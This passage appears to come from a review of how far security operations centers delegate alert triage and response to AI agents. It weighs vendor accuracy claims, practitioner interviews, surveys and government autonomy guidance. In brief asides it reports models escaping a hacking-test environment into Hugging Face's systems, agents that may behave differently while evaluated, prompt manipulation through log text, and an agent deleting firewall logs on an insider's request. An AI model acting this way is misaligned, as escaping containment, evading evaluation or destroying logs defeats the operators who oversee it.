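The measured times include interruptions, so they overstate how long the work took. A2's saving could be anywhere from about 1% to 50%, and A5's times show a saving only if A5 brought mostly complex tickets. The analysts all said that the agent saved them time, but such impressions can be very inaccurate, as they were for the novices in Microsoft's Copilot trial. By the end, A2 no longer worked tickets without the agent, which suggests that it was useful but also that a SOC could lose its ability to compare work with and without the agent.

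Microsoft has looked for savings on a larger scale, using observational data from organizations that adopted its generative AI tools. Its researchers found that using Security Copilot was associated with a 30% reduction in the mean time to resolve an incident, but they warned that factors they could not observe prevented them from establishing a cause. Microsoft marketing material instead describes the 30% as a reduction that organizations using Security Copilot report.

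An organization might, for example, buy the assistant in the same quarter it hires analysts or rewrites its noisiest detection rules. Any of these changes would shorten the time to resolve incidents. Comparing each organization with its own past would control for stable differences between organizations, such as size, but not for other changes made when it adopted the assistant.

A shorter resolution time isn't always an improvement, either. An analyst who accepts a wrong "harmless" verdict in two minutes also lowers the average.

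*Generative AI in Live Operations* (Bono, Grana and colleagues, 2025) added measures that come closer to measuring quality, including the number of alerts per incident, which would fall if teams stopped attacks earlier. A quicker response to the supercomputing center's database intrusion, for example, would have prevented many of its alerts. Microsoft marketing reports a 23% drop and attributes it to Copilot. But alerts per incident also fall when a team retunes its rules, or when an intruder does little that the rules can detect.

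### What agreement with analysts measures

Vendors can collect far more cases than universities can, since their products handle alerts for many customers. Their published accuracy figures are company claims, and most measure agreement with the company's own analysts.

CrowdStrike (2025), a security vendor, announced that its triage agent agreed more than 98% of the time with the decisions of expert analysts on Falcon Complete, its team that monitors customers' systems. The company presented this agreement as proof of accuracy, and a later product page describes the same comparison as "over 98% accuracy".

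An agreement rate is the share of alerts on which the agent and the analysts reached the same verdict. Because the analysts' verdicts are assumed to be correct, the rate rises when both miss the same attack and falls when the agent catches an attack the analysts missed. Like the share of correct closures, it depends heavily on the base rate. If analysts call 2% of alerts attacks, an agent that closes every alert agrees with them 98% of the time.

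Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

where chance agreement is the rate expected if the two gave their verdicts in the same proportions but at random. For the agent that closes everything, κ is 0. For the university's 108 tickets, where the verdicts matched 67% of the time, κ is about 0.5. Kappa doesn't help with shared mistakes, because it still has only the two sets of verdicts to compare.

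The agent and the analysts are likely to share mistakes here because the agent is trained on the analysts' decisions. According to CrowdStrike, every triage decision and response by the Falcon Complete team feeds the models behind its agents, so the models learn the team's habits, including any wrong ones. The university's agent was not trained on its analysts' verdicts, but those analysts read the agent's draft before deciding, which also makes agreement more likely. CrowdStrike says its experts review the agent's decisions for errors and blind spots. The number of errors they find would be more informative than the agreement rate, especially if they also check alerts that both the agent and the team closed.

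CrowdStrike's *Teaching AI to Reason Through Detection Triage*, from August 2026, gives more detailed figures for a newer, specially trained 30-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. On real Windows alerts kept out of its training, the model agreed with the human label 82.6% of the time, compared with about 55% to 71% for general-purpose models. The 82.6% covers every alert in the test, but the 2025 announcement does not specify which alerts its 98% covers, so comparing them does not establish whether the agent got better or worse.

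Results for the alerts on which the model is most confident are more useful for deciding what to delegate, because the model could close or escalate those alerts with little human involvement. CrowdStrike set the confidence cutoff so that 98% of "harmless" verdicts and 99% of "attack" verdicts above it were correct. With this cutoff, the model recognized 64.8% of the harmless alerts and 53.0% of the real threats, compared with 21.8% and 34.7% for an earlier design that gave a label without reasoning.

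If 98% of the model's closures at this setting are correct, it closes about 13 real threats for every 648 harmless alerts. The company nevertheless calls these closures safe. Under the review rule, if a review costs $10 and reviewers catch 80% of the real threats, checking every closure would pay when a missed attack costs more than about $625. If they catch half, the threshold is $1,000. The 2% error rate applies to the mix of alerts in the test and would be lower where real threats are rarer.

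The cutoff also depends on a separate model. In *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models*, the research behind that post, Khanna, Nandan and colleagues (2026) found that after a model reasons to a verdict, the probability it assigns to that verdict no longer reliably indicates whether the verdict is correct. They trained a second model to read the reasoning and estimate the chance of an error. When they used an untrained model instead, recall at the high-confidence setting fell to zero. A SOC that lets an agent close alerts above some stated confidence therefore needs to test the confidence figure as well as the verdicts.

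CrowdStrike assumed rather than measured the time its agent saves per alert. Its 2025 announcement claims that the agent saves customers more than 40 hours a week on average. The company calculated this by multiplying the number of alerts by five minutes, so 40 hours corresponds to 480 alerts a week. If analysts would otherwise have ignored two-thirds of them, as in the survey that Mohsin and colleagues cite, the saving would be about 13 hours.

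### Why missed attacks rarely appear

Bono and colleagues came closest to measuring errors in live operations. They counted how often teams reopened closed incidents, since reopening an incident suggests a mistake the first time. After the researchers filtered the data, adopting the AI tool was associated with a 68% drop in the probability of reopening. Without the filtering, the drop was 19% and could have been due to chance.

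A team reopens an incident only if someone notices it was wrongly closed. Suppose a team wrongly closes ten incidents and colleagues later notice five. If an assistant's polished reports led colleagues to notice only two, reopenings would fall by 60% with no change in the number of mistakes. A real improvement in accuracy could produce the same drop, so the number of reopenings can't show whether the team made fewer mistakes or colleagues noticed fewer of them.

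The way analysts choose tickets also hides errors. At the university, analysts chose which tickets to give the agent and may have kept the strangest ones, which may be the most likely to involve an unfamiliar attack. At eSentire, confidentiality rules kept some of the most sensitive evidence away from the model. Error rates from cases that people chose to delegate would probably underestimate the error rate of a SOC that delegates its whole queue.

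Most importantly, nobody re-examines the closed tickets. Banstola and colleagues suggest hiring independent analysts to redo some of theirs. Even if these analysts redid all 71 tickets closed as benign and found no attacks, up to 4% of such closures could still be attacks, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would require rechecking about 3,000 closed tickets and finding no attacks, which is 500 hours of work at ten minutes each.

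## Interviews and surveys on what practitioners delegate and why

Ticket records can show which parts of an agent's draft analysts kept, but rarely why. Interviews, forum posts and surveys supply some of the reasons, but they are weak evidence of how well an agent does the work, because most practitioners are describing unchecked impressions.

Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organizations between January 2025 and April 2026. The interviewees were seven analysts, nine security engineers, three red teamers, and six security chiefs or SOC managers. All had used language models, and 19 worked in Europe. Each placed possible uses of a model on a grid of impact and feasibility, drew an ideal workflow that included a model, and then argued against that workflow. The exercise started from the assumption that a model belongs in the workflow, which may have made the answers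 more favorable.

*Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 892 posts written on three Reddit security forums between December 2022 and September 2025. The posters may have been franker than interviewees would be. But the researchers could not verify that any of them worked in a SOC, and Reddit users tend to be keener on new technology than security staff in general.

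Practitioners repeatedly mention seven considerations when they discuss delegation: whether the task is language work or security judgment, how much it depends on knowledge of the organization, how easy the result is to check, how easy the action is to undo, how sensitive the data is, who answers for a mistake, and how many alerts are waiting.

### Language work and security judgment

Thurner's interviewees rated summaries and incident reports as useful and feasible. One security chief reasoned that summarizing reports of new threats is a language task, which is what these models are for. An engineer whose team was testing model-written incident reports doubted that customers would accept their quality, but later told the researchers that the SOC was using the reports in production.

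The practitioners were much less confident about detection. About half could imagine a model picking out attacks from raw logs, but they rated this hard to do. One red teamer wanted fixed rules to raise the alarms, because an alarm should not depend on chance. A security chief pointed out that the organization's systems produce millions of log entries a day, far too many to feed to a model.

Phishing falls in between, since judging an email is partly a matter of language. One analyst's SOC ran a model over more than 300 emails that had got past its spam filters, and the analyst was pleasantly surprised by how well it did. If all the emails were phishing, though, the test could not show whether the model can tell phishing from legitimate email.

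On Reddit, people discuss triage more than any other use, but those who already use a model mostly use it for scripts and reports:

| Task | Share of posts about any use | Share of posts about uses already adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Triage and incident response | 43% | 18% |
| Writing scripts and search queries | 27% | 28% |
| Reports and documentation | 26% | 26% |
| Threat analysis | 17% | 6% |

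The type of tool also varied by task. Of the 105 posts about scripts and reports that named a type of tool, 94 named a general chatbot such as ChatGPT. Of the 74 such posts about triage, 44 named a security product. An analyst can start using a chatbot without asking anyone, while a security product needs a budget, access to the logs and a manager's approval. Slow purchasing may therefore explain part of the gap between talk and practice.

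Opinions in the posts follow a similar pattern. Of the 64 comments on speed, 54 were favorable, compared with only 3 of the 58 on reliability. The posts probably make the tools look less reliable than they are, because someone whose tool keeps giving right answers has little reason to post about it.

Writing and summarizing also require judgment about what to include, as the gaps in the model-written summaries at Google showed. A SOC that delegates its reports because it considers them only writing is still delegating some security decisions.

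### Knowledge of the organization

A SOC manager in Thurner's study described a model that kept flagging the nightly backups as data theft. Large encrypted transfers at night look like an intruder copying files out, and the model had no information that the organization had scheduled them.

Adding the backups to the agent's instructions would stop these false alarms, but, as with the students' tunnels, a general description would also lead the agent to dismiss an intruder's activity that looked similar. Naming the backup server, its destination and the hour would make it much harder for an intruder to go unnoticed.

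About half of the interviewees blamed wrong answers mainly on missing context. One engineer said that SOCs could not give models the right data. Another described customers who own many security tools that don't work together or that nobody has finished installing. Thurner and colleagues caution that SOC staff are not experts on language models and may misjudge why they fail. Test results support this caution, since Tsegai and colleagues' agents often dismissed real attacks even after finding relevant records.

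As a remedy, nearly all the interviewees mentioned retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches the organization's own documents and adds relevant passages to the model's input. Only one, a security chief, reported using it, in a system for training new staff. Nobody had trained a model further on their own SOC's data. One red teamer said SOCs don't have a suitable data set.

### How easily someone can check the result

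Nath and colleagues suggest that people first adopt language models for writing scripts and drafting reports because they choose these tasks themselves and can verify the output. An analyst can test a script before using it and compare a draft report with the ticket.

Checking a model's work can also take up the time it saves. One Reddit user had a model write text-matching patterns for firewall rules, had to correct them, and wasn't sure the model had saved any time. Another, whose employer had replaced its playbook software with a language model, reported spending nearly four times as much effort correcting the model as handling incidents.

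Some model output is harder to check than it looks. Many interviewees have a model translate questions in everyday language into the SIEM's query language, and one security chief praised this because it requires no technical knowledge. But a query that searches the wrong field may run without an error and find nothing, and someone without technical knowledge is unlikely to notice the mistake.

A model is often most useful to people who are least able to check its output. One red teamer had to read a log from a Cisco wireless controller in an unfamiliar format. Giving the model the log and the device's documentation helped a lot, but someone who can't read a log can't easily tell whether the model has misread it. Some interviewees argued that only experts reliably notice a model's errors, which conflicts with the common view that models help junior staff most. The university SOC's decision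 to keep its agent from new analysts fits the interviewees' argument.

One Reddit user tested a model by asking it about malware that did not exist, and the model described it anyway. This quick test can expose a tendency to invent facts, but not to omit them.

People who insist on checking a model's work may have little time to do it. A senior analyst on Reddit said that a model which prepares each alert had cut average triage time from around 45 minutes to less than two, though much of the original 45 minutes may have been waiting time. The analyst does not let the model take any action and described the policy as "trust but verify", but a person can't verify much in under two minutes.

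### How easily someone can undo an action

Two analysts in Thurner's study disagreed about letting software act on its own during an incident. One, who works for a company that monitors its customers' systems, considered automated action too risky. The other, who works in an organization's own SOC, thought acting late was riskier, and said an administrator could unlock an account the next day if the software locked it by mistake.

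Under the approval rule from the theory section, the dispute depends on how often the agent locks accounts wrongly and how much damage an attacker could do while a lock awaits approval. Suppose a wrong lock costs $480 because an employee loses a day of work, and approval costs $10 and stops four out of five wrong locks. If 5% of the agent's locks are wrong, approval saves money only when a real attacker would do less than about $10 of damage during the wait, so the agent should usually lock the account at once. If 30% are wrong, which is roughly the error rate of containment actions in Barnes's simulation, approval saves money unless the attacker would do more than about $150 of damage.

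The harm from wrongly locking an account also depends on the account. A hospital can't wait until the next day to unlock the account its prescription system uses. A SOC manager in the study gave two other examples of damaging mistakes, blocking a legitimate partner's web domain and isolating a critical server. The two analysts may have disagreed because an outside provider may not know which of a customer's accounts are critical and has to explain each mistake to that customer. A SOC could accept both arguments by letting the agent lock ordinary employees' accounts and requiring approval for a list of critical ones.

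Few people on Reddit reported letting a model act alone. Five posts described handing whole classes of routine work to a model with little human involvement. In one, a security chief described a system that isolates machines and disables suspicious accounts. Another user recommended treating a model like an intern, who may gather information and speak up but should not touch anything critical.

Closing an alert seems safe by this criterion because anyone can reopen it with a click, but nobody does so without a reason. One Reddit user's team has a model assess noisy, low-impact alerts and shows a person only the outliers. How safe this is depends on how the team identifies low-impact alerts. Severity ratings would be a poor guide, because most of the attack alerts in Rieger and colleagues' tests were rated low.

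Most interviewees wanted models to lean toward false alarms, because a person can dismiss a false alarm but may never see a missed attack. One security chief said that SOCs had gone "from chasing ghosts to missed attacks". An agent that leans this way will leave analysts more alerts to read, so it will save them less time.

### Sensitive data

All but one of the 25 interviewees distrusted the companies that provide language models, and almost all thought that running models on their own computers would easily solve the problem. Yet 19 said they used commercial cloud models in their SOC.

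Bans on public chatbots don't always work. One security chief described employees who forwarded data to their private email accounts to paste it into ChatGPT. A Reddit user's company blocked public chatbots because staff kept entering company data into them.

Restricting what a model can see limits what it can do, and this probably affected the analysts at eSentire. A Reddit user wrote that a tool needs access to internal data to be useful, but that this access is a large risk. One red teamer found a misconfigured Microsoft Copilot that revealed the salaries of all employees. A triage agent with access to the whole SIEM could expose much more, and attackers can try to manipulate it through text in the logs it reads.

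Some providers limit the damage by separating their customers. One interviewee's company gives each customer its own server and separates its language model tools the same way. This prevents leaks between customers, but it also stops the agent from using what it learned from an attack on one customer to recognize the same attack on another.

### Who answers for a mistake

One security chief asked whether the analyst, the SOC manager, the security chief or the vendor is responsible when a model makes a mistake. This interviewee said that customers whose files an attacker has encrypted will want somebody to be accountable and won't care how advanced the technology was.

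Requiring a person to approve each decision formally settles who is accountable, but interviewees also said that analysts feel less accountable when they share a decision with an AI. A SOC manager described how reviews can lapse. The tool works day after day, so people skip one review, then another, until the model is making more and more of the decisions and nobody has noticed. A SOC could move from level 2 to level 4 this way without anyone deciding to.

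Interviewees gave other reasons for over-reliance, including inexperience, habit, time pressure, exhaustion, and explanations that sound convincing even when they are wrong. Some admitted that they don't always check a model's output. In almost every interview, participants gave over-reliance the highest rating of the five risks the researchers presented. The researchers had defined it as "excessive dependence", which is bad by definition, so the wording may have raised its rating.

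Rapid7's *AI Is Working in the SOC* (2026) reports a survey of 500 security professionals by the research firm Omdia, in which executives were 1.6 times as likely as practitioners to be highly concerned about AI governance. Rapid7 sells a monitoring service and has an interest in presenting governance as something customers can buy.

### Alert volume

The security chiefs in Thurner's study called automation essential because they receive too many alerts for people to handle. One, at a company with more than 150,000 employees, had already automated part of the response to "impossible traveler" alerts, which flag logins to one account from places too far apart for someone to travel between in the time between logins.

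TechSpective (2026) describes a survey by the research firm Ponemon Institute in which SOCs investigated fewer than half of their alerts. Crogl, which sells AI for security operations, commissioned the survey and benefits from a low figure. But if the figure is roughly right, many of the alerts an agent handles would otherwise have gone uninvestigated. Even an agent that misses many attacks would then be useful, as long as analysts keep investigating the alerts they would have without it.

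Small error rates also matter when the volume of alerts is large. One Reddit user said that an agent had reduced half a million alerts and events a month to between one and three relevant alerts a day. If one in 100,000 of the items it set aside belonged to an attack, the agent would miss about five such items a month.

At AIDA's cost of 11 cents per alert, half a million alerts a month would cost $55,000. On Reddit, 30 of 35 comments on cost were negative, and one user said that even minimal use of Microsoft's Security Copilot could cost as much as a full-time employee. In 11 posts, users preferred ordinary automation, such as fixed rules and scripts, for problems that always have the same answer. For a nightly backup, a fixed rule is cheaper than an agent and easier to inspect.

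### How many SOCs use AI, and under what rules

*2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports answers from 444 people who work in monitoring or security operations. Of these, 79% use AI or machine learning, 36% as a defined part of their SOC's operations and 43% outside any defined workflow. The question covers older machine learning as well as language models, so the share using language model agents is lower than 79%.

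When a SOC has no defined workflow, nobody has decided how much to delegate. One analyst may use a model's output as a starting point while another copies its verdict into the ticket, and the SOC's manager can't tell how each alert was handled. Crowley considers this an organizational problem and warns of confident, well-formatted output that no one has the expertise to challenge. The vendor Swimlane, which distributes the same survey under the title *2026 SANS Security Operations Center (SOC) Survey*, says the findings point to gaps that AI-powered automation can close. Horizon3.ai, which sells automated penetration testing, sponsored the survey. SANS sells training, so findings about a lack of skills suit its business too.

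*2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) describes a separate survey of 536 IT and security professionals. In it, 78% said their organization actively uses AI in its cybersecurity strategy, up from 50% a year earlier. Every respondent's organization was already adopting AI or planning to, so the figure does not apply to organizations in general. Of the respondents, 41% use generative AI for security tasks under a strict policy, and 39% use it informally with no policy. Half of a separate group of 57 security leaders reported a formal program for managing AI risk, compared with 36% of practitioners. The leaders may work at better-organized companies, or some practitioners may not know about their organization's program.

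Satisfaction with AI is lower than adoption. The SANS Institute's *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (2025) ranked AI and machine learning at the bottom of its list of technologies by satisfaction. In early 2026, SOC-CMM, whose maturity model SOCs use to assess themselves, surveyed about 200 SOCs. About 10% said AI had delivered excellent value, 19% good value, and 71% some value or none. The SOC-CMM figures come from an article in The Hacker News (2026) contributed by Conifers, which sells AI agents for SOCs.

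Conifers argues that the satisfied 10% use AI that connects every stage of security work, which describes its own product. The article's figures don't establish this. They show that 65% of SOCs use AI products without customizing them, and the article states that this group reports the least value. SOCs that customize their tools probably also have more skilled staff, which alone could explain the difference. The article also reports that the use of AI agents grew 118% in a year but doesn't give the starting point, so use could have grown from 5% of SOCs to 11% or from 30% to 65%. In *SOC Maturity Report 2026 outcomes* (2026), a post on its own forum, SOC-CMM describes its year-on-year results as still relatively short-term.

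### Decisions that people would leave unreviewed

Bromiley also reports the tasks for which respondents were confident in AI decisions without human interaction. They could choose as many as they liked:

| Task | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Classifying threats | 49% |
| Ranking weaknesses by priority | 40% |
| Triaging or prioritizing alerts | 37% |
| Incident response | 37% |
| Confirming that a threat is real | 30% |
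| Detecting unusual behavior | 29% |

The order mostly fits the criteria from the interviews. Classifying a known threat requires little knowledge of the organization, while recognizing unusual behavior requires knowing what is normal there, as with the backups. No task had the support of a majority of respondents, although their organizations were all adopting AI or planning to.

Some of the answers are hard to reconcile. At least 7% of respondents trusted AI to respond to incidents without review but not to confirm that there was an incident. Respondents also trusted it more with triage than with confirming threats, although triage usually involves deciding whether a threat is real. The triage option also included prioritization, which may explain the higher trust in AI for triage, since ranking alerts for a person to read is much safer than closing them. Closing alerts wasn't one of the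 options, so the table doesn't show how many people would let AI close them without review. Only 10% of respondents were SOC analysts, so most of these opinions come from people who may not triage alerts.

Respondents to this survey reported delegating more to AI than interviewees did. The most common use was investigating incidents (47%), and 39% used AI for automated incident response. For generative AI, 56% of respondents used it to analyze logs and 40% to write incident reports, while the interviews suggest the opposite order. "Automated incident response" could include conventional playbooks with a small AI component, and analyzing logs could mean asking a chatbot to explain one line. Still, 7% of those who use AI, about 29 people, described their deployment as fully autonomous, with very little oversight. Five Reddit posts described such deployments.

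In red teaming, 61% of respondents now use AI, up from 33% in 2025. They most often cited the benefit of generating repair steps and action items from the findings (61%), which a person can read before acting on them. Their top concern was preventing automated attacks from damaging working systems (52%), and such damage is hard to undo. These answers suggest that practitioners apply similar criteria when delegating offensive and defensive tasks.

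Bromiley works for Prophet Security, which sells an AI agent that investigates alerts, and the security vendor Backslash sponsored the survey. Unfavorable results don't necessarily hurt such companies, because a vendor can present other products' failures as a reason to buy its own.

### Errors that teams notice and errors they count

About two-thirds of Bromiley's respondents said that guidance from an AI security tool had led their team in the wrong direction at least once in the past year. Forty-two percent said this had happened at least six times, and 9% said more than 20 times.

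We can't calculate error rates from these counts because they don't include how often the teams used the tools. An agent that handles 100 alerts a day and errs as often as AIDA did on its test alerts (19 times in 1,247) would make about 550 mistakes a year. A team with that workload that remembers 20 has either a much better agent or many mistakes that it never noticed. The 32% who said they had never been led astray could include both the teams with the best tools and the teams that check least.

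The share of practitioners who report significant shortcomings in AI threat detection and response rose from 45% to 63%, but this rise is hard to interpret for the same reason. More people used AI in 2026, and for more tasks, so they had more opportunities to see it fail.

Interviewees feared missed attacks most, but few teams measure them. Among Bromiley's respondents, 45% track savings in time and cost, 41% the reduction in false alarms, 37% precision, and only 25% recall. A team that tracked only savings and false alarms would rate an agent a success even if it closed every alert, including those for real attacks.

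To validate AI, 52% of teams hold periodic reviews, 49% study incidents afterwards, 41% run the AI alongside traditional systems, and 29% compare it with industry benchmarks. Studying an incident can reveal that the AI closed an early alert, but only if someone eventually discovered the attack. Running two systems side by side reveals attacks that only one caught, but not attacks that both missed.

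User reports can reveal some of the attacks that the AI missed. In Crowley's survey, 77% said that problems reported by users trigger a response from their SOC. When such a report turns out to be a real intrusion, the team can search for earlier alerts from the same machine or account and count how many the AI had closed. A recall figure based on these cases would be too high, because it would leave out every attack that no user noticed, but it could still help the three-quarters of Bromiley's respondents who have no recall figure.

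## Published rules on how much autonomy to give an agent

Many respondents to Bromiley's survey use generative AI for security tasks without a policy. A team that wants a written rule can adopt one from government cyber agencies, which published several in 2026, or from researchers and vendors. The agencies base their rules mainly on how much harm a mistake would do and whether someone could undo it. Their two main guides set no numerical threshold for the agent's accuracy.

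### Two guides that pull apart

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) recommends using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never granting them broad access to critical systems. CISA, the US civilian cyber agency, wrote the guidance with the US National Security Agency and the cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, and announced it on May 1 (CISA, 2026). It covers agents of every kind, including ones that approve payments or install software.

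The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026) came out the same month and deals specifically with security teams. In August, NCSC-NZ's *Opportunities for AI in Cyber Defence* (2026) presented it as joint guidance from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, with no US agency listed. Under the guidance, a person should approve any action that has a high impact or changes the state of a system, and autonomous actions should be "narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible".

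Locking an account falls under both rules. It changes the state of a system, so a person should approve it. It is also narrow and easy to reverse, so the agent may do it alone if someone has approved it beforehand. The rules are consistent only if a person can approve a whole class of actions in advance. For example, a SOC manager might approve a playbook that locks ordinary employees' accounts for an hour under stated conditions, and the agent would then run it without asking each time.

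Another passage supports this reading. During a surge of incidents, AI could run several response playbooks in parallel "at machine speed" while people keep oversight of high-impact decisions. Oversight is weaker than approval, so this arrangement is closer to level 3 than to level 2.

The guides are harder to reconcile with each other. Containing an intrusion is rarely low-risk or non-sensitive, so a SOC that strictly followed *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* would keep agents away from most of the response work that the other guide encourages. Four of the six agencies behind the stricter guide also endorsed the more permissive guide.

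### What moves a task up a level

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* contains the more complete scheme for raising autonomy in stages. An organization first classifies an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. The system's designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions need approval. The agencies suggest requiring several agents to agree on moderate-stakes actions, and a person to approve high-stakes ones as well. Deleting logs always requires a person's approval. In one of the guide's invented scenarios, an insider asks a software-update agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes them because its permissions allow it.

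Agreement between agents is weak protection if they make the same mistakes, as the designs that Tsegai and colleagues compared sometimes did.

The organization then widens the agent's access in phases, using continuous evaluation to decide when to expand or reduce it. The agencies recommend rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly, but they give no similar trigger for expanding them. They also do not state how long a trial should last or how many errors would end it.

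A trial period also has two weaknesses as a test. The agencies warn that agents may change their behavior while someone is evaluating them. A trial may also contain hardly any attacks. At the supercomputing center's base rate, 10,000 alerts would include about one from a successful compromise, so the trial would give a good measure of false alarms but little evidence about missed attacks.

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated its advice after events in July. During a test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models had broken out of their test environment through an unknown software flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agency noted that OpenAI had deliberately switched off its usual safeguards for the test. It advised organizations to start with lower-risk uses and to increase autonomy "only as confidence and assurance measures mature",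 but did not define confidence.

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the interim advice of August 20 from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is to work out first how much autonomy a system requires. Organizations should then name the people responsible for the agent, make sure they can halt it immediately, and regularly reassess whether its autonomy is still in proportion to the risk they accept. The NCSC plans to replace this advice with formal guidance. Asking how much autonomy a task requires separates SOC tasks quite well. An agent can trace an address to a device without authority to decide anything, but it may need that authority to triage reported phishing emails, because most of the time saved in Bono's trial came from emails that analysts never opened.

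The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published a preliminary draft of *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), which applies NIST's voluntary cybersecurity framework to AI. One of the draft's three focus areas is using AI for defense. A summary in the National Law Review highlights human oversight of AI actions and advises companies to apply guardrails and human-in-the-loop controls to AI-assisted tools. NIST took comments on the draft until January 30, 2026. A later NIST workshop report, meant to inform the next draft, includes participants' ideas for more specific risk-based guidance.

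### Where the numbers come from

Vendors, researchers and individual SOCs have all published rules that include numbers. The vendor CrowdStrike based its confidence cutoff on accuracy targets of 98% and 99%, which it chose itself and applied to its own test alerts. The university SOC requires analysts to have six months' experience before using the agent.

A cutoff on an agent's confidence also only partly fits the agencies' rule that people decide when approval is necessary. People set the cutoff, but the agent produces the score that determines whether an alert clears it. Khanna and colleagues found that such scores can be unreliable after a model has reasoned to a verdict.

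Mohsin and colleagues calculate an agent's autonomy as A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T), where T is its trust score. If the weights λ₁ and λ₂ add up to 1, the first bracket can't exceed 1, so A can't be lower than T. An agent with a trust score of 0.9 would then get at least 0.9 autonomy on every task, even the most dangerous.

A SOC can use the review rule to put its own number on the agencies' advice. Suppose a review costs $10, a reviewer would catch 80% of the agent's misses, and a missed attack costs $5,000. Closing without review makes sense once fewer than one closure in 400 is an attack. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is that low, the SOC would have to recheck about 1,200 closures and find no attacks. By comparison, CrowdStrike's cutoff allows one error in 50 closures on its test alerts.

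### The same three tasks under two schemes

The table applies the Australian guide for security teams and the formula to three tasks. The formula's columns use equal weights and illustrative scores: complexity 0.4 and risk 0.4 for the phishing report, 0.2 and 0.4 for the account, and 0.4 and 0.8 for the server.

| Task | *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* | Formula, trust 0.5 | Formula, trust 0.9 |
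|---|---|---|---|
| Close a phishing report as harmless | No clear rule | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Lock an ordinary employee's account | Agent acts alone if a person has approved the playbook in advance | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Isolate a production server | A person approves first | 0.70 | 0.94 |

On Mohsin and colleagues' scale, 0.94 already counts as full autonomy, so a trusted agent could do all three tasks alone. The schemes' recommendations are roughly the same for the account and differ most for the server.

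Neither scheme works well for the server. The guide requires approval whether the agent is wrong once in 20 isolations or once in 2,000, and whether or not an attacker is encrypting files at that moment. The formula accounts for the agent's record, but its harm score can't exceed 1. In the earlier examples, a wrong isolation cost $100,000, 500 times as much as a wrong lock at $200, but the risk scores here differ by only a factor of two.

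The expected savings support the guide's call for approval on this task, even with a good agent. If only one isolation in 200 were wrong and an approver would stop four out of five wrong ones, each approval would cost $10 and save $400 on average. Approval would therefore be worthwhile unless the wait let a real attacker do more than about $390 of damage. An intruder who is already destroying data could easily do more than that during the wait, so a blanket approval rule would be a mistake.

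Isolation also shows a limit of using reversibility as a test. Reconnecting a server can take only a minute, but it doesn't recover the orders customers abandoned while it was offline.

The guide is least helpful on closing the phishing report. A wrong closure usually goes unnoticed, yet closing seems to pass every test for autonomous action because it is narrow and formally reversible. In one of the guide's scenarios, a SOC platform triages alerts and passes the important ones to analysts, and the organization gradually gains confidence in the platform's "ability to suppress false positives". If analysts see only the alerts passed on to them, they can't tell whether the suppressed ones were really false positives. The formula has the same gap, because its trust score includes past performance and unreviewed closures look like successes.

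The joint guide on agents does better here because it includes likelihood as well as impact and reversibility. By the phishing trial's figures, about one in 37 emails that Microsoft's agent closed would be phishing. Recording that rate alongside the harm from a stolen password would at least give a SOC the right quantities to discuss.

### Speed against approval

The argument for letting agents act without waiting for approval is that attackers now move faster. According to *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence*, attackers use AI to find weaknesses sooner and exploit them faster once found, which leaves defenders less time to respond. Having to approve each containment step would also overwhelm a small team handling several incidents at once.

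The UK government plans to build a national defense out of AI agents through an initiative called Cyber Shield, according to Conventus Law's *UK National Cyber Security Centre calls for input*. The agents would first find weaknesses and threats at machine speed, and later move toward fixing them automatically. Futurescot reports that the plan includes automatic measures across the whole country, such as quickly blocking web domains known to be malicious. The plan also depends on AI that system owners can trust to make safe changes in real time, and some of the six capabilities it requires still need research. It is evidence that officials want agents to work at this speed, but it doesn't show that agents are ready to do so.

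Vendors have a commercial interest in the same argument. Google, for example, sells both the triage agent whose verdict can start remediation and the platform that runs the playbook.

Another argument for requiring human approval is that an agent can act faster than people can monitor it, so a mistake may spread before anyone notices. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports this as one of the NCSC's reasons for caution. The agencies conclude in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* that organizations should put resilience, reversibility and containing risk ahead of efficiency until security practices and standards mature.

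They also argue that when several agents each handle part of a decision, it can be hard to find out which one caused an error. If an intruder takes over an agent, the agent's actions look legitimate because they appear in the logs under a trusted identity. The Australian guide for security teams therefore leaves accountability for outcomes with the human defender.

But requiring a person to sign off guarantees only that someone is answerable. The same guide lists over-reliance and "oversight fatigue" among the risks of using AI, and in the phishing trial nearly half of the analysts who saw the agent's verdict accepted a planted miss. An approver who clicks through 200 requests in a shift will be blamed for errors they had little chance of catching.

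Approving actions in advance partly answers both arguments. The manager who approves the account-locking playbook is responsible for every account it locks, can examine the conditions without an attack in progress, and doesn't delay the response when one comes. Advance approval works for actions that people can describe beforehand and whose worst outcome is tolerable, but not for an unfamiliar intrusion on a critical server, where speed and judgment both matter most.

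Neither guide includes a measurement of the damage caused by waiting for approval. In the *Dynamic Reasoning* simulation, human review added roughly 20 minutes to the median containment time. In the supercomputing center's intrusion, an analyst cut the server off almost three and a half hours after the first alert. An agent that recognized the attack at the first alert and then waited half an hour for approval would have stopped it almost three hours sooner. Most of the delay that night was in noticing the attack, and an agent can shorten that part without authority to act. But the saving depends on someone being awake to approve the request at 3:45 a.m. A SOC without a night shift would need an on-call approver or a short list of preapproved actions.

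## How errors come to light

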